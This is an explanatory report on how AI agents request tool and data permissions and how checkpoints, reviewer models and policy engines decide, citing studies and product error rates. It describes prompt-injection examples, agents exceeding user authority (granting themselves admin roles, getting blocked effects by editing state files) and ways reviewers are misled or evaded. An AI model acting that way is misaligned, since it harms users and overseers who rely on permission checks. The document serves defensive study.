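# Runtime access control for AI agents: how agents ask for tools and data, and how requests and reputations are gamed

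## What does it mean for an AI agent to ask for permission while it works?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a mailbox, a database or a web browser, that carries out a task over several steps and chooses those steps as it works. Access control is the part of computer security that deals with who may use which resource, and under what conditions. Administrators can set most permissions for conventional software before it runs, because its programmers have already written down what it will do. Partway through a task, however, an agent often needs a tool or a piece of data that nobody approved beforehand, and a person or a piece of software has to decide whether to allow it.

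The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and its arguments (for example, "send email" with an address and a text). Ordinary software around the model runs the operation, so the model never accesses a mailbox or a database directly. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a cycle in which the model reads the text in its context and proposes an action, then the software executes the action and adds the result to the context for the next step. The order of the calls depends on what the model reads along the way. Agents also hand parts of a task to other agents, which may hand them on again.

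Agents reach many tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting them to external tools and data. A service runs an MCP server that lists its tools, the model picks one, and the server carries out the call. *MCP in production* (Kearns, 2026) gives the example of a server with a single tool that adds an item to a shopping cart. Few access problems arise with one user on one machine, but once a dozen agents use the same server, each needs a credential that prevents it from accessing other customers' carts. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers download the MCP software kits over 400 million times a month, and the company's directory for its assistant Claude lists more than 950 servers.

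### A report and a missing table

This example is adapted from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026). A user asks an assistant to prepare a quarterly sales report from a set of approved records, have a second agent review it, and send the result to Alice, a contact at a partner company. Halfway through, the totals do not add up. The assistant finds it needs a table of refunds, which nobody mentioned when the task began and which the finance department keeps in a different database.

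A principal is any person, agent or service on whose authority an action takes place. Here the user, the assistant and the reviewing agent are all principals. A permission is a rule that allows one kind of operation on one kind of resource, such as reading the approved records. The grant is the set of permissions that the user gives the assistant for this task, with its conditions. An approval is an explicit yes, from a person or a designated reviewer, to a sensitive action or to a wider grant. The refunds table lies outside the grant, so the assistant doesn't have permission to access it, even if its connection to the finance database makes the call possible.

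Permission for one step also does not cover the next. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent needs separate permission to read a record, pass it to an outside analysis service, share the draft with a reviewing agent and send the report abroad. If finance lets the assistant read the refunds table, that does not give Alice a right to its contents.

### The path of one request

The assistant first proposes a tool call to read third-quarter data from the "refunds" table. At this point the call is only text, so nothing has happened outside the model.

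A checkpoint, known to security engineers as a "policy enforcement point", then intercepts the call. It is software that sits outside the model, between the proposal and the tool. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's choice to call a tool is never itself an authorisation decision. A line in the agent's instructions, such as "ask before sending", is not a checkpoint, because the model will usually, but not always, follow it.

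The checkpoint compares the call with the policy, the rules for allowing a request, refusing it or passing it to a reviewer. If the policy lets sales assistants read refund data, the call goes through. If the policy forbids this, the checkpoint refuses the call. If the policy requires approval, the task waits for an answer from a person or a reviewer model, a separate AI model that stands in for the person. A bare "allow this action?" is little help to a person. Surapani and colleagues recommend showing the operation, its arguments, the data concerned and the sources that influenced the request, and letting the person narrow the permission as well as refuse it. They also warn that people who are asked too often start to approve requests mechanically.

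If the answer is yes, the system presents a credential, a digital proof of permission, to the database. Restrictions can be lost at this stage. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an assistant to send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential that grants a general permission to send mail. Because the credential is genuine, the mail service would also deliver the summary to Bob.

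The effect comes last, when the database returns the table or the message leaves the organisation. The administrator can still block further reading of the table after that, but cannot recall a message that Alice has received.

A checkpoint close to the model on this path has more information about the task, but an agent may be able to reach the tool by another route. It is hard to avoid a checkpoint close to the database, but that checkpoint may receive only a valid credential and a table name. Surapani and colleagues therefore favour several checkpoints in layers.

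Common toolkits for building agents do not necessarily check whether a particular tool call is allowed. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools the model can use, but none, by default, checks the values in each call against a policy before running it. A payment tool open to the model will therefore accept any account number the model supplies, provided the number has the right format and the key's general limits allow it. Developers can add the missing check. The audit covers particular versions of the code and was done by a single researcher, who also offers his own remedy.

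MCP now supports a limited form of asking for permission. Under the 28 July 2026 revision, an agent's software can start with narrow permissions and request broader ones when a server rejects a call because its permissions are insufficient. Surapani and colleagues note that this mechanism governs only the connection between one client and one server. The mechanism does not convey the task's purpose or the limits that should apply when the assistant passes work to the reviewing agent.

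### Established models of access control

Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles. The assistant might hold the role "sales reporting", which covers the approved records but no finance tables. This is easy to administer but coarse, because adding the refunds table to the role would give every assistant with that role access to the table in every task.

Attribute-based access control uses rules about the requester, the resource, the action and the circumstances. For example, a rule might let an agent read a finance table if its user works in sales, the table holds no customer names and the purpose is internal reporting. Such rules can closely fit each case if the system has a reliable source for each attribute.

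A capability token is an unforgeable credential that itself specifies what its holder may do, to which resources, and until when. Finance could issue the assistant a token to read third-quarter refunds for the next hour, and the assistant could pass a narrower one to the reviewing agent. Narrowing a token's permissions before passing it on is called attenuation.

All these models are based on the principle of least privilege, which means that an agent should hold no more permissions than its task needs. The assistant should therefore have read-only access to the refunds table, not to the whole finance database. Surapani and colleagues conclude that no single model suits agents and that practical systems will have to combine them.

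### The confused deputy and prompt injection

A confused deputy is a program that someone steers into using its privileges for the wrong party. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine instructions) had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to write its debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing data because it had permission to write in that directory.

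According to Hardy, the compiler "serves two masters", with some authority from each and no way to keep the two apart. His solution was to use capabilities. A user who wants output in a certain file gives the compiler a capability for that file, which both identifies the file and authorises the compiler to write to it. A user with no right to the billing file has no such capability to give.

This situation arises easily with agents. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a user who can't access the personnel database but asks an agent that can for a list of all salaries. The report assistant could go wrong in the same way if it ran under an account with broad rights to finance data. A checkpoint that verified only the assistant's rights would release the refunds table to a user with no right to see it.

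In a prompt injection attack, an outsider hides instructions in material the agent reads to divert it from the user's task. For example, one of the approved records might contain a line telling the assistant to copy the report to Bob. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a confused deputy problem, because the outsider has no permission to send anything and gets the agent to use the user's permission. In their example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to email salary information to an outside address. The checkpoint refuses both the salary lookup and the email because the task never covered them, so it does not need to detect that the invitation is an attack.

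Models do propose such calls. Mellafe Zuvic reports a benchmark of 27 models in which injected text presented a forbidden action as necessary for the user's task. The twelve cheaper models attempted the action in about 60 per cent of trials on average, and the fifteen flagship models in about 19 per cent. The attempts took place in a sealed test environment, so none was a breach. Results varied widely within both groups, and one flagship model never attempted the action.

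Researchers disagree somewhat about how far Hardy's solution applies to AI agents. Surapani and colleagues hold that the confused deputy problem cannot arise in a system built strictly on capabilities, because the deputy has no spare authority for an outsider to borrow. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) objects that the classic remedies assume the deputy can tell instructions from data. A language model cannot do so reliably, since both arrive as text in the same input, and the paper concludes that designers should move authority entirely out of the model's reach. The two positions are closer than they seem, because capabilities limit what a misled agent can do but do not ensure that it uses them for the right purpose. If the assistant holds one capability for the refunds table and another for sending mail to Alice, injected text may still persuade it to send Alice the refund data, but cannot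 make it write to Bob.

### Why permissions fixed in advance fit agents badly

The obvious response is to decide everything at the start. Zhou and Zhang give three reasons why this works poorly for agents.

**The plan is incomplete when the user hands over authority.** An agent may discover a resource only after examining earlier results, as the assistant did with the refunds table. It can also find tools and other agents during the task, which is why *Overlaying Governance* (2026) considers methods that assume a predefined set of states impractical. What the task "needs", moreover, depends on the plan. Zhou and Zhang write Π_q(g) for the plans that reach a goal g at an acceptable quality q, A(π) for the permissions that a plan π requires, and G for the permissions in the current grant. The agent should first look for

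π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G,

that is, an adequate plan that stays within what it already has. A request for more access is in order when the search finds none, although the agent can also offer a reduced result or ask the user to clarify the goal. If the user would accept a report of gross sales, the assistant has no need of the refunds table. If the user wants net sales, it probably does.

Overreach is hard to define for the same reason. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) define privilege escalation as any action outside the minimal set that the user's request requires, but they acknowledge that this set is often unknown in advance. An agent may request the refunds table for legitimate bookkeeping or because of injected text, and the request looks identical in both cases.

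**Text can influence an agent even when its source has no authority to do so.** Suppose a user allows an assistant to email Alice. A trusted company directory supplies her address, and a retrieved document says to copy Bob. Using the address stays within the user's permission, but copying Bob would require a wider permission, which only the user or another authorised person can give. Both pieces of text look relevant and appear in the same context, so a system can treat them differently only if it records where each came from and which decisions that source may influence.

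**The conditions behind an approval can change before the work is finished.** Alice may leave the partner company while the message to her waits in a queue, or the reviewing agent may carry on with a draft that the user has dropped. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that a security control may fail during the task, or the organisation's tolerance for risk may change. Expiry dates help only in part because they aren't tied to the task's progress, so a credential can remain valid for an hour after the report has gone out. Checking again at every step would catch more of these changes but cause more interruptions.

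### What the decision rests on

Decisions during the task therefore seem unavoidable, and they require facts. Before releasing the refunds table, finance would want to know what the task is, why the report needs the table, whether a less intrusive plan would do and whether the user has agreed. The agent often supplies the answers. Surapani and colleagues observe that an attribute-based rule may rest on "attributes produced by the very model it governs". The assistant's statement that the table is essential and that the user approved may be accurate, or it may be a misreport, which is a false or slanted statement about its need, purpose, ability or approval, whether caused by error, injected text or something else. Organisations accept comparable statements from employees partly because other safeguards apply. An employee with full access may still hold back out of professional duty or concern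 for their career, and *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* notes that agents do not inherently respond to such incentives.

The alternative is to rely on evidence about the agent from elsewhere. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a technical specification, lets access to MCP servers depend on a trust score, a number that estimates how safely an agent will use its access. When such a score draws on other parties' reports of past behaviour, it is a reputation. Finance no longer has to take the assistant's word, but it now has to trust whoever wrote the reports, and the agent's operator may have written some of them under false identities.

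## Who answers permission requests in today's agents, and how well?

In most commercial agents, a request that fixed rules do not settle goes to the user or to a reviewer model. The best-documented examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, coding agents that write and run software on a user's computer. Both originally relied on the user, and both companies now also offer a reviewer model. These agents do much of their work through shell commands, typed instructions to the operating system. A shell command can start any program, delete files or send data over the network, so a single wrong approval can do a lot of damage.

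### Approval by the user

Under manual review, Claude Code asks the user before it runs commands or changes files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. Anthropic concludes that many people approve individual prompts by reflex, a habit known as approval fatigue.

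The approval rate alone does not prove this, because most prompts concern routine commands that an attentive user would approve too, and a plan gives the user more to disagree with, such as a choice of design. Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules cover an interpreter such as Python, which runs whatever code it receives, so in practice they let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

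OpenAI observed the same behaviour among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority let Codex run every command beginning with "python" without asking. Frequent prompts can therefore reduce security, because users avoid them by approving broad groups of commands in advance.

### A test with 1,053 people

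To measure how well people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded the tester's answer, and the dangerous command never ran.

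The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode, the reviewer model in Claude Code, blocked 937, or 89 per cent. It stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that auto mode allowed. Adding these testers as a second check would have raised the share of commands caught by just over half a percentage point, and 110 would still have got through. The testers also became less careful with repetition. They blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, whereas auto mode's rate stayed level.

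The size of this gap is uncertain. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result when it made that product the default. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and a developer with months of work at risk might read more closely. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the study does not show how either side handles a request that is acceptable in one situation and harmful in another. Anthropic also did not report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions.

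A second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026. Anthropic took sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data, and had a model grade the harm in each. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions. This comparison avoids an artificial setting, but users had chosen their own mode, and those who approve by hand may do different work from those who use auto mode.

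### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes the route of a tool call.

1. Fixed rules apply first. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* specifies that a rule forbidding a call, or requiring the user's answer, takes effect before any model reviews the call.
2. Tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run at once. So do calls that the user has approved in advance through a narrow rule. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one covering all Python commands, because they would let the most dangerous calls skip review.
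3. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review. Anthropic's reasoning is that users can inspect them later through version control, software that keeps a history of changes.
4. Everything else goes to the reviewer model, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the call, a second stage considers the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.
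5. If the reviewer refuses, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision returns to the user. When no user is present, the program stops.

The reviewer's written instructions include more than twenty default block rules, which cover destroying data, sending data outside, weakening security and interfering with other people's work. By default it trusts only the code repository the agent is working in, though an organisation can add its own servers and domains. It then checks whether the user authorised the specific action, which is a stricter test than whether the action serves the user's goal. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing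 data and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked this because the role went far beyond the request.

Delegating a subtask to another agent needs its own check, because the second agent receives the instruction as though it came from a user and everything in it looks authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the assignment before passing it on. It also reviews the second agent's actions before returning the results, in case hidden instructions diverted the agent during the task.

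Anthropic has since made some refusals absolute. The reviewer should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, so a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### Hiding the agent's explanation

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes everything else the agent has written and all tool results.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user "implicitly approved" a deletion earlier or that a resource certainly belongs to the agent. Anthropic also removes tool results, because prompt injection usually enters through them. The reviewer rarely needs them, since it can refuse an action that the user never asked for without recognising the attack behind it, as in the calendar example.

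Anthropic compared this arrangement with two alternatives. A reviewer that also received the agent's messages and the tool results did worse on cases where an agent had exceeded its instructions. A reviewer that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions the user had plainly requested, so the reviewer seems to need the user's messages as context.

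The drawback is that the reviewer often cannot determine where a detail came from, such as whether a new address for the sales report is from the company directory or from a planted line. Anthropic accepts this because the design protects against injected text. It has since restored some of the missing context by having software supply facts directly, which, unlike the agent's explanations, do not depend on the agent's honesty. For example, software now gives the reviewer the current state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, and reports whether the destination of an upload is public or private.

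With the rest removed, much depends on the user's messages. *Ajar* (2026), a study that measures how much excess privilege agent defences leave open, tested auto mode inside Claude Code. Auto mode allowed every call tested when the instruction to make the call was in the user's input. It is designed to defer to the user, but this may also give undue weight to text the user has pasted from elsewhere.

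A separate filter scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they appear to contain hidden instructions. An attacker then has to get past the filter, divert the agent and produce a call that the reviewer classifies as consistent with the user's request.

### Error rates from 17 to 81 per cent

A reviewer can err by blocking a harmless action (a false positive) or allowing a dangerous one (a miss). Anthropic's figures from March 2026 show how, across the two stages, fewer errors of one kind come with more of the other.

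| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff (false positives) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions (misses) | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside (misses) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also clears some actions that the first stage had rightly flagged. The 17 per cent miss rate is the most realistic estimate but also the least precise, because it comes from only 52 cases. About nine of them were missed, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30 per cent.

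In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code changes), and the agent overwrites the project's shared history. The reviewer accepts the remark as permission, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

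*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of this weakness, used 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets or the acceptable level of risk were not. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary by the Chinese technology outlet Machine Heart, lists the four tasks as cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting build files. The researchers varied how precisely the user named the target, how many objects an action could affect and how much was at stake. Claude Code then carried out the tasks, and a Claude model, with human verification, judged whether each of the 253 resulting changes was authorised.

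Of these changes, 142 exceeded what the user had authorised, and auto mode stopped only 27. It missed the other 115, or 81 per cent (confidence interval 73.8 to 87.4 per cent). Some of the misses happened because the third step of the route lets edits inside the project through without review. When the expected command was unavailable, the agent often got the same effect by editing a file that recorded the system's state. The published rates and counts imply that 51 of the misses were such edits and that the reviewer considered and allowed the other 64. Leaving out the file edits lowers the miss rate only to 70.3 per cent, so something else must explain most of the gap between this result and Anthropic's 17 per cent.

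The difference probably comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic collected incidents from ordinary work, whereas Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side and left the user's wording vague. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the workload and see no contradiction. Their 81 per cent figure does not predict how often auto mode fails in ordinary use, but it does show that the reviewer is weak where consent is unclear, which fits Anthropic's own diagnosis. The reviewer also seems to respond to how risky an action looks. According to Machine Heart, it missed 94.4 per cent of unauthorised actions that affected a single object, but 77.6 per cent of those with the widest reach. It blocked 34.8 per cent of authorised actions in high-risk settings, compared with 9.2 per cent in low-risk ones.

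### Commands whose text looks harmless

Even a reviewer that correctly judges what the user has agreed to may not know what a command will do. For example, "make clean" is commonly used to remove temporary build files, but it runs whatever steps the project's configuration file lists under that name, and those might delete the source code.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a reviewer that runs each command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's working environment, then runs the command with the network switched off. It sends a reviewer model a short report of the effects, such as changed files and attempted connections. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

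The researchers tested this on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Without any review, 71.6 per cent of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7 per cent with auto mode and 6.9 per cent when Caper took over the approval step inside Claude Code. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the rates were 19.7 per cent without review, 14.8 per cent with auto mode and 10.0 per cent with Caper. For both products, the researchers used an agent model and a reviewer model from other companies, so the results apply more to the design of auto mode than to the service Anthropic sells. They also built the set of 102 tasks around the kind of harm that Caper can detect.

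In the same experiments, a reviewer did best when it received only the command and the report of effects. Each dangerous task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A reviewer that received only the command allowed harm in 44.1 per cent of dangerous tasks and blocked 52.0 per cent of the harmless twins. Adding the whole conversation reduced harm to 17.6 per cent but increased blocked twins to 61.8 per cent. Adding the report of effects as well reduced harm to 7.8 per cent and blocked twins to 1.0 per cent. With only the command and the report, harm fell to 1.0 per cent and no twins were blocked. However, secretly destroying a file was always wrong in these tasks. In ordinary work a user may want a file deleted, and a reviewer cannot know that without the user's messages.

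Wu and colleagues note that Caper's trial runs cover only shell commands and that it can undo only changes inside the sealed environment. A harmful program might also detect the trial and wait until it ends to act. Neither set of tasks included such an attack.

### OpenAI's auto-review for Codex

Codex starts in a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can read files, edit those in a designated folder and run commands without network access. The agent needs no approval for actions inside the sandbox, but it has to ask before going beyond it, for example to reach a website or change a file elsewhere. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, part of the Codex documentation, describes an optional setting that sends these requests to a second Codex agent. The setting doesn't change the sandbox's limits.

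Trębacz and colleagues argue for separating the agent that does the task from the agent that approves its actions. Training rewards the main agent for finishing the task, which creates pressure to treat a required approval as an obstacle. The second agent only has to decide whether the action should run.

OpenAI's reviewer sees the user's messages and the tool calls. Unlike Anthropic's, it also sees the agent's visible progress messages and relevant tool results, though not the agent's private reasoning. It can make read-only lookups too, but rarely does. The extra information helps the reviewer trace where a name or an address came from, but also exposes it to the agent's persuasion and to injected text, both of which Anthropic tries to exclude.

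OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* states that the reviewer may approve even high-risk actions if the user has authorised them clearly enough. After a refusal, the agent must find a substantially safer way or ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, end the current turn. The user can overrule a refusal for one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer still checks the retry and can refuse it again if the policy does not let users overrule that kind of block.

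Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. Manual approval would have meant 720 interruptions, but the reviewer approved 713 of the actions and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer alternative, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

An approval rate of 99 per cent is even higher than that of the users whom Anthropic describes as clicking by reflex. The rate is therefore a poor measure of either decider, and a better one is how many dangerous requests each stops. In tests on artificial cases, the Codex reviewer refused 90.3 per cent of actions that exceeded the user's instructions and 99.3 per cent of actions caused by prompt injection. The second figure falls to 90.2 per cent when deleting and tampering with data are included. OpenAI gives no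 sample sizes and considers many of the missed deletions too minor to matter.

The company also reports that, in its own tests, people and automated attackers misled the reviewer into approving commands without the user's consent. It warns that a model that hides its purpose might submit a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where no review takes place.

### Tests with deliberate attacks

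Anthropic commissioned two outside evaluations of auto mode before making it the default. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer against a first set of attacks, and Apollo then tested it on a second set that Anthropic had never received. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. In the second set, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, which suggests that the improvement extended beyond the attacks Anthropic had received.

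The other evaluation compared Claude Code with Codex. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review. The difference is limited evidence about the reviewers, because attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09 per cent of the time on average even with all checks switched off, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Auto-review cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent. The test also left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser tools, and OpenAI released a new version of auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

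A system that blocks every attack in a fixed test set may still be vulnerable to other attacks. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, a commentary, describes an attack on auto mode that the researcher Rehberger published on 26 August 2026. The reported success rate was 60 to 80 per cent, based on very small samples.

### Five commercial agents

Company evaluations show how a reviewer performs on selected requests, but not whether a product applies the settings its users choose. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested this and also surveyed 21 research systems. In late May and early June 2026, they opened new accounts for five agents and granted each a few permissions where the product allowed it, such as access to a test mailbox or a folder. They gave each agent tasks under every available setting, then withdrew the permissions and checked whether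 the agent still had access.

| Agent | Who decided | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, chat | The user, sometimes a reviewer model | The setting "Needs approval" did not always lead to a prompt |
| Claude Cowork, for desktop tasks | The user | Users could not withdraw access to a folder within the app, and old sessions kept it |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | The user | Every action covered by a permission needed approval, with no way to give it in advance |
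| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nobody | The remote browser had no permission settings, and the agent opened Gmail freely |
| Codex | The user, or a reviewer model if switched on | Auto-review applied to every tool in the session or to none |

In the most serious finding, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected for that action. According to the browser's log, the system had marked the call as needing no approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July and informed Anthropic on 2 July. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users had no reliable way to answer every request themselves.

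Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents tend to offer either constant prompts or a reviewer model that users can barely inspect or control. Their criticism of reviewer models is somewhat too harsh on the coding agents, since both Claude Code and Codex let users edit the reviewer's written policy. But a model still interprets that policy, so users cannot be sure how it will apply a new rule. The researchers also had no access to the products' internal workings, and the products change quickly.

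### From coding agents to other apps

Auto mode began as a research preview, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* advised people to use it in isolated environments. On 14 August 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the main individual and team plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that it is the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

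On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps from the following week, again for new sessions on individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list neither this rollout nor any change to the "Needs approval" setting up to 6 November. According to the notes, Anthropic began merging Cowork into ordinary Claude conversations on 16 September, so the two products that Michael and Roesner examined are becoming one.

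Anthropic's published safety data cover only Claude Code, not the other apps in this expansion. A coding agent works largely on files whose earlier versions the user can restore, which is Anthropic's stated reason for leaving project edits unreviewed. The other apps can also send email and change calendars through connected services, where a mistaken approval often cannot be reversed.

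## How can fixed rules decide on each tool call?

Because a reviewer model's decisions are hard to predict, many researchers leave the final decision to ordinary code, which compares each tool call with a written policy. The code always returns the same answer for the same call, policy and record of earlier steps. Most of these schemes still use a model, usually to help write the policy, and they differ mainly in how much depends on the model.

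### Three stages and three aims

Michael and Roesner tested commercial agents and also surveyed 21 systems, proposed between 2024 and 2026, that apply permissions to individual users. They divide this process into three stages. First, someone states a policy, for example that the sales report may go only to Alice. The system then converts the policy into an internal form, such as a rule that the recipient field of every email must contain Alice's address. Finally, the system enforces the rule on each call. If the system derives the wrong rule, the error is easy to overlook because enforcement still works correctly.

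The survey also identifies three aims: little effort for the user, a policy language with a formal definition, and deterministic enforcement, in which no model judges the call. Twelve systems pursue the first aim, eleven the second and twelve the third. Of the twelve that save users effort, five also enforce deterministically and two have formal specifications, but no system fully achieves all three aims. This is probably because designers usually save effort by having a model guess or translate what the user wants. Michael and Roesner nevertheless believe the three aims are technically compatible.

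The survey names two systems as the closest, Prudentia and *AC4A* (2026), but Prudentia asks the user too often and AC4A lacks a concrete formal definition of its policies. By the survey's own labels, AC4A also falls short on enforcement, because tool developers supply the checking functions and may use AI in them. None of the 21 systems comes with a proof that its enforcement code is correct, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

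### A procedure with three possible answers

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, set out a complete decision procedure. Agentao is open-source software that runs an agent inside another application, the host. Each of its rules has a condition on the tool's name, a condition on the arguments, a condition on the state of the session, and an outcome, which is allow, ask or deny. A rule applies only if all three conditions hold. For every call, the software works through these steps and stops at the first one that produces an answer:

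1. Deny the call if a built-in safety check classes it as unsafe.
2. Deny it if the session is read-only and the tool can change something.
3. Deny it if it matches a prohibition set for this particular run.
4. Go through the rules of the user or host in order, and return the outcome of the first match.
5. Do the same with the rules of the current mode. One mode, for example, allows controlled edits to project files but asks before broad shell commands.
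6. If nothing has matched, ask when the tool's own settings require confirmation, and otherwise allow the call.

Suppose the user has forbidden email to anyone except Alice for this run, and a host rule requires approval to read the refunds table. A call to email Bob is refused at step 3. A call to read the refunds table passes the first three steps and pauses at step 4 to ask for the user's approval. If the user declines, the agent is told that the call was cancelled and can continue without the table.

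The order of the steps settles conflicts between rules. A broad "allow" rule at step 4 cannot cancel a prohibition for one run, because the software applies the prohibition first. The rule does cancel a tool's own confirmation requirement, which the software checks only at step 6. The last step allows any call that no rule covers, unless the tool is marked as needing confirmation. This fits poorly with Jin and colleagues' stated aim that the software should refuse when authority is ambiguous. A stricter default would refuse every unmatched call and so block more useful work. Jin and colleagues do not claim a formal safety guarantee.

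### Rules written by hand

*Progent* (2025) offers developers a language for writing such rules, based on JSON, a common text format for structured data. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments, and can specify what happens after a refusal. For example, a rule might let the assistant read a table only if the call specifies the "refunds" table and the third quarter.

Surapani and colleagues list five levels at which least privilege applies: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, which values the call may contain, how much of the result the model receives, and how much authority a second agent inherits. A list of permitted tools covers only the first level, which is why conditions on arguments matter.

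Hand-written rules give the developer full control, but they take work and are easy to get wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that *Progent*'s guarantees hold only if the rules are correct and complete. Progent includes tools that check for badly formed rules and overlapping conditions, but these cannot detect a rule the developer forgot to write. The rules also apply only to tool calls, so if injected text makes the assistant put a false total in the report, they may still allow every call.

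Real instructions often depend on what has already happened, which makes them harder to write as rules. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined the instruction files that developers write for coding agents in public software projects. In 90 per cent of the projects, the files restricted the order of steps, for example by forbidding the agent to commit code before running the tests. More than 40 per cent contained nested conditions, such as allowing internet access only for queries to an official service.

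Progent can also change its rules during a task. After a tool returns a result, a model checks whether the restrictions need updating. *Extending the Formalism* warns that instructions hidden in the result may lead the model to loosen the restrictions. Zhou and Zhang, however, describe Progent as requiring approval for any expansion of the policy, which would prevent this. The two accounts may describe different versions of the system.

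### Rules derived from the task

A developer cannot foresee every task, so some systems write a new policy for each request. *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) presents one such system, Conseca, in which a model writes the policy from the user's request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer has marked as trusted. Ordinary code then checks each action the agent proposes against this policy. When the code refuses an action, it returns the reason, and the agent can propose another action or ask the user to confirm. The model that writes the policy receives no untrusted material, so an instruction planted in a sales record cannot influence the rules.

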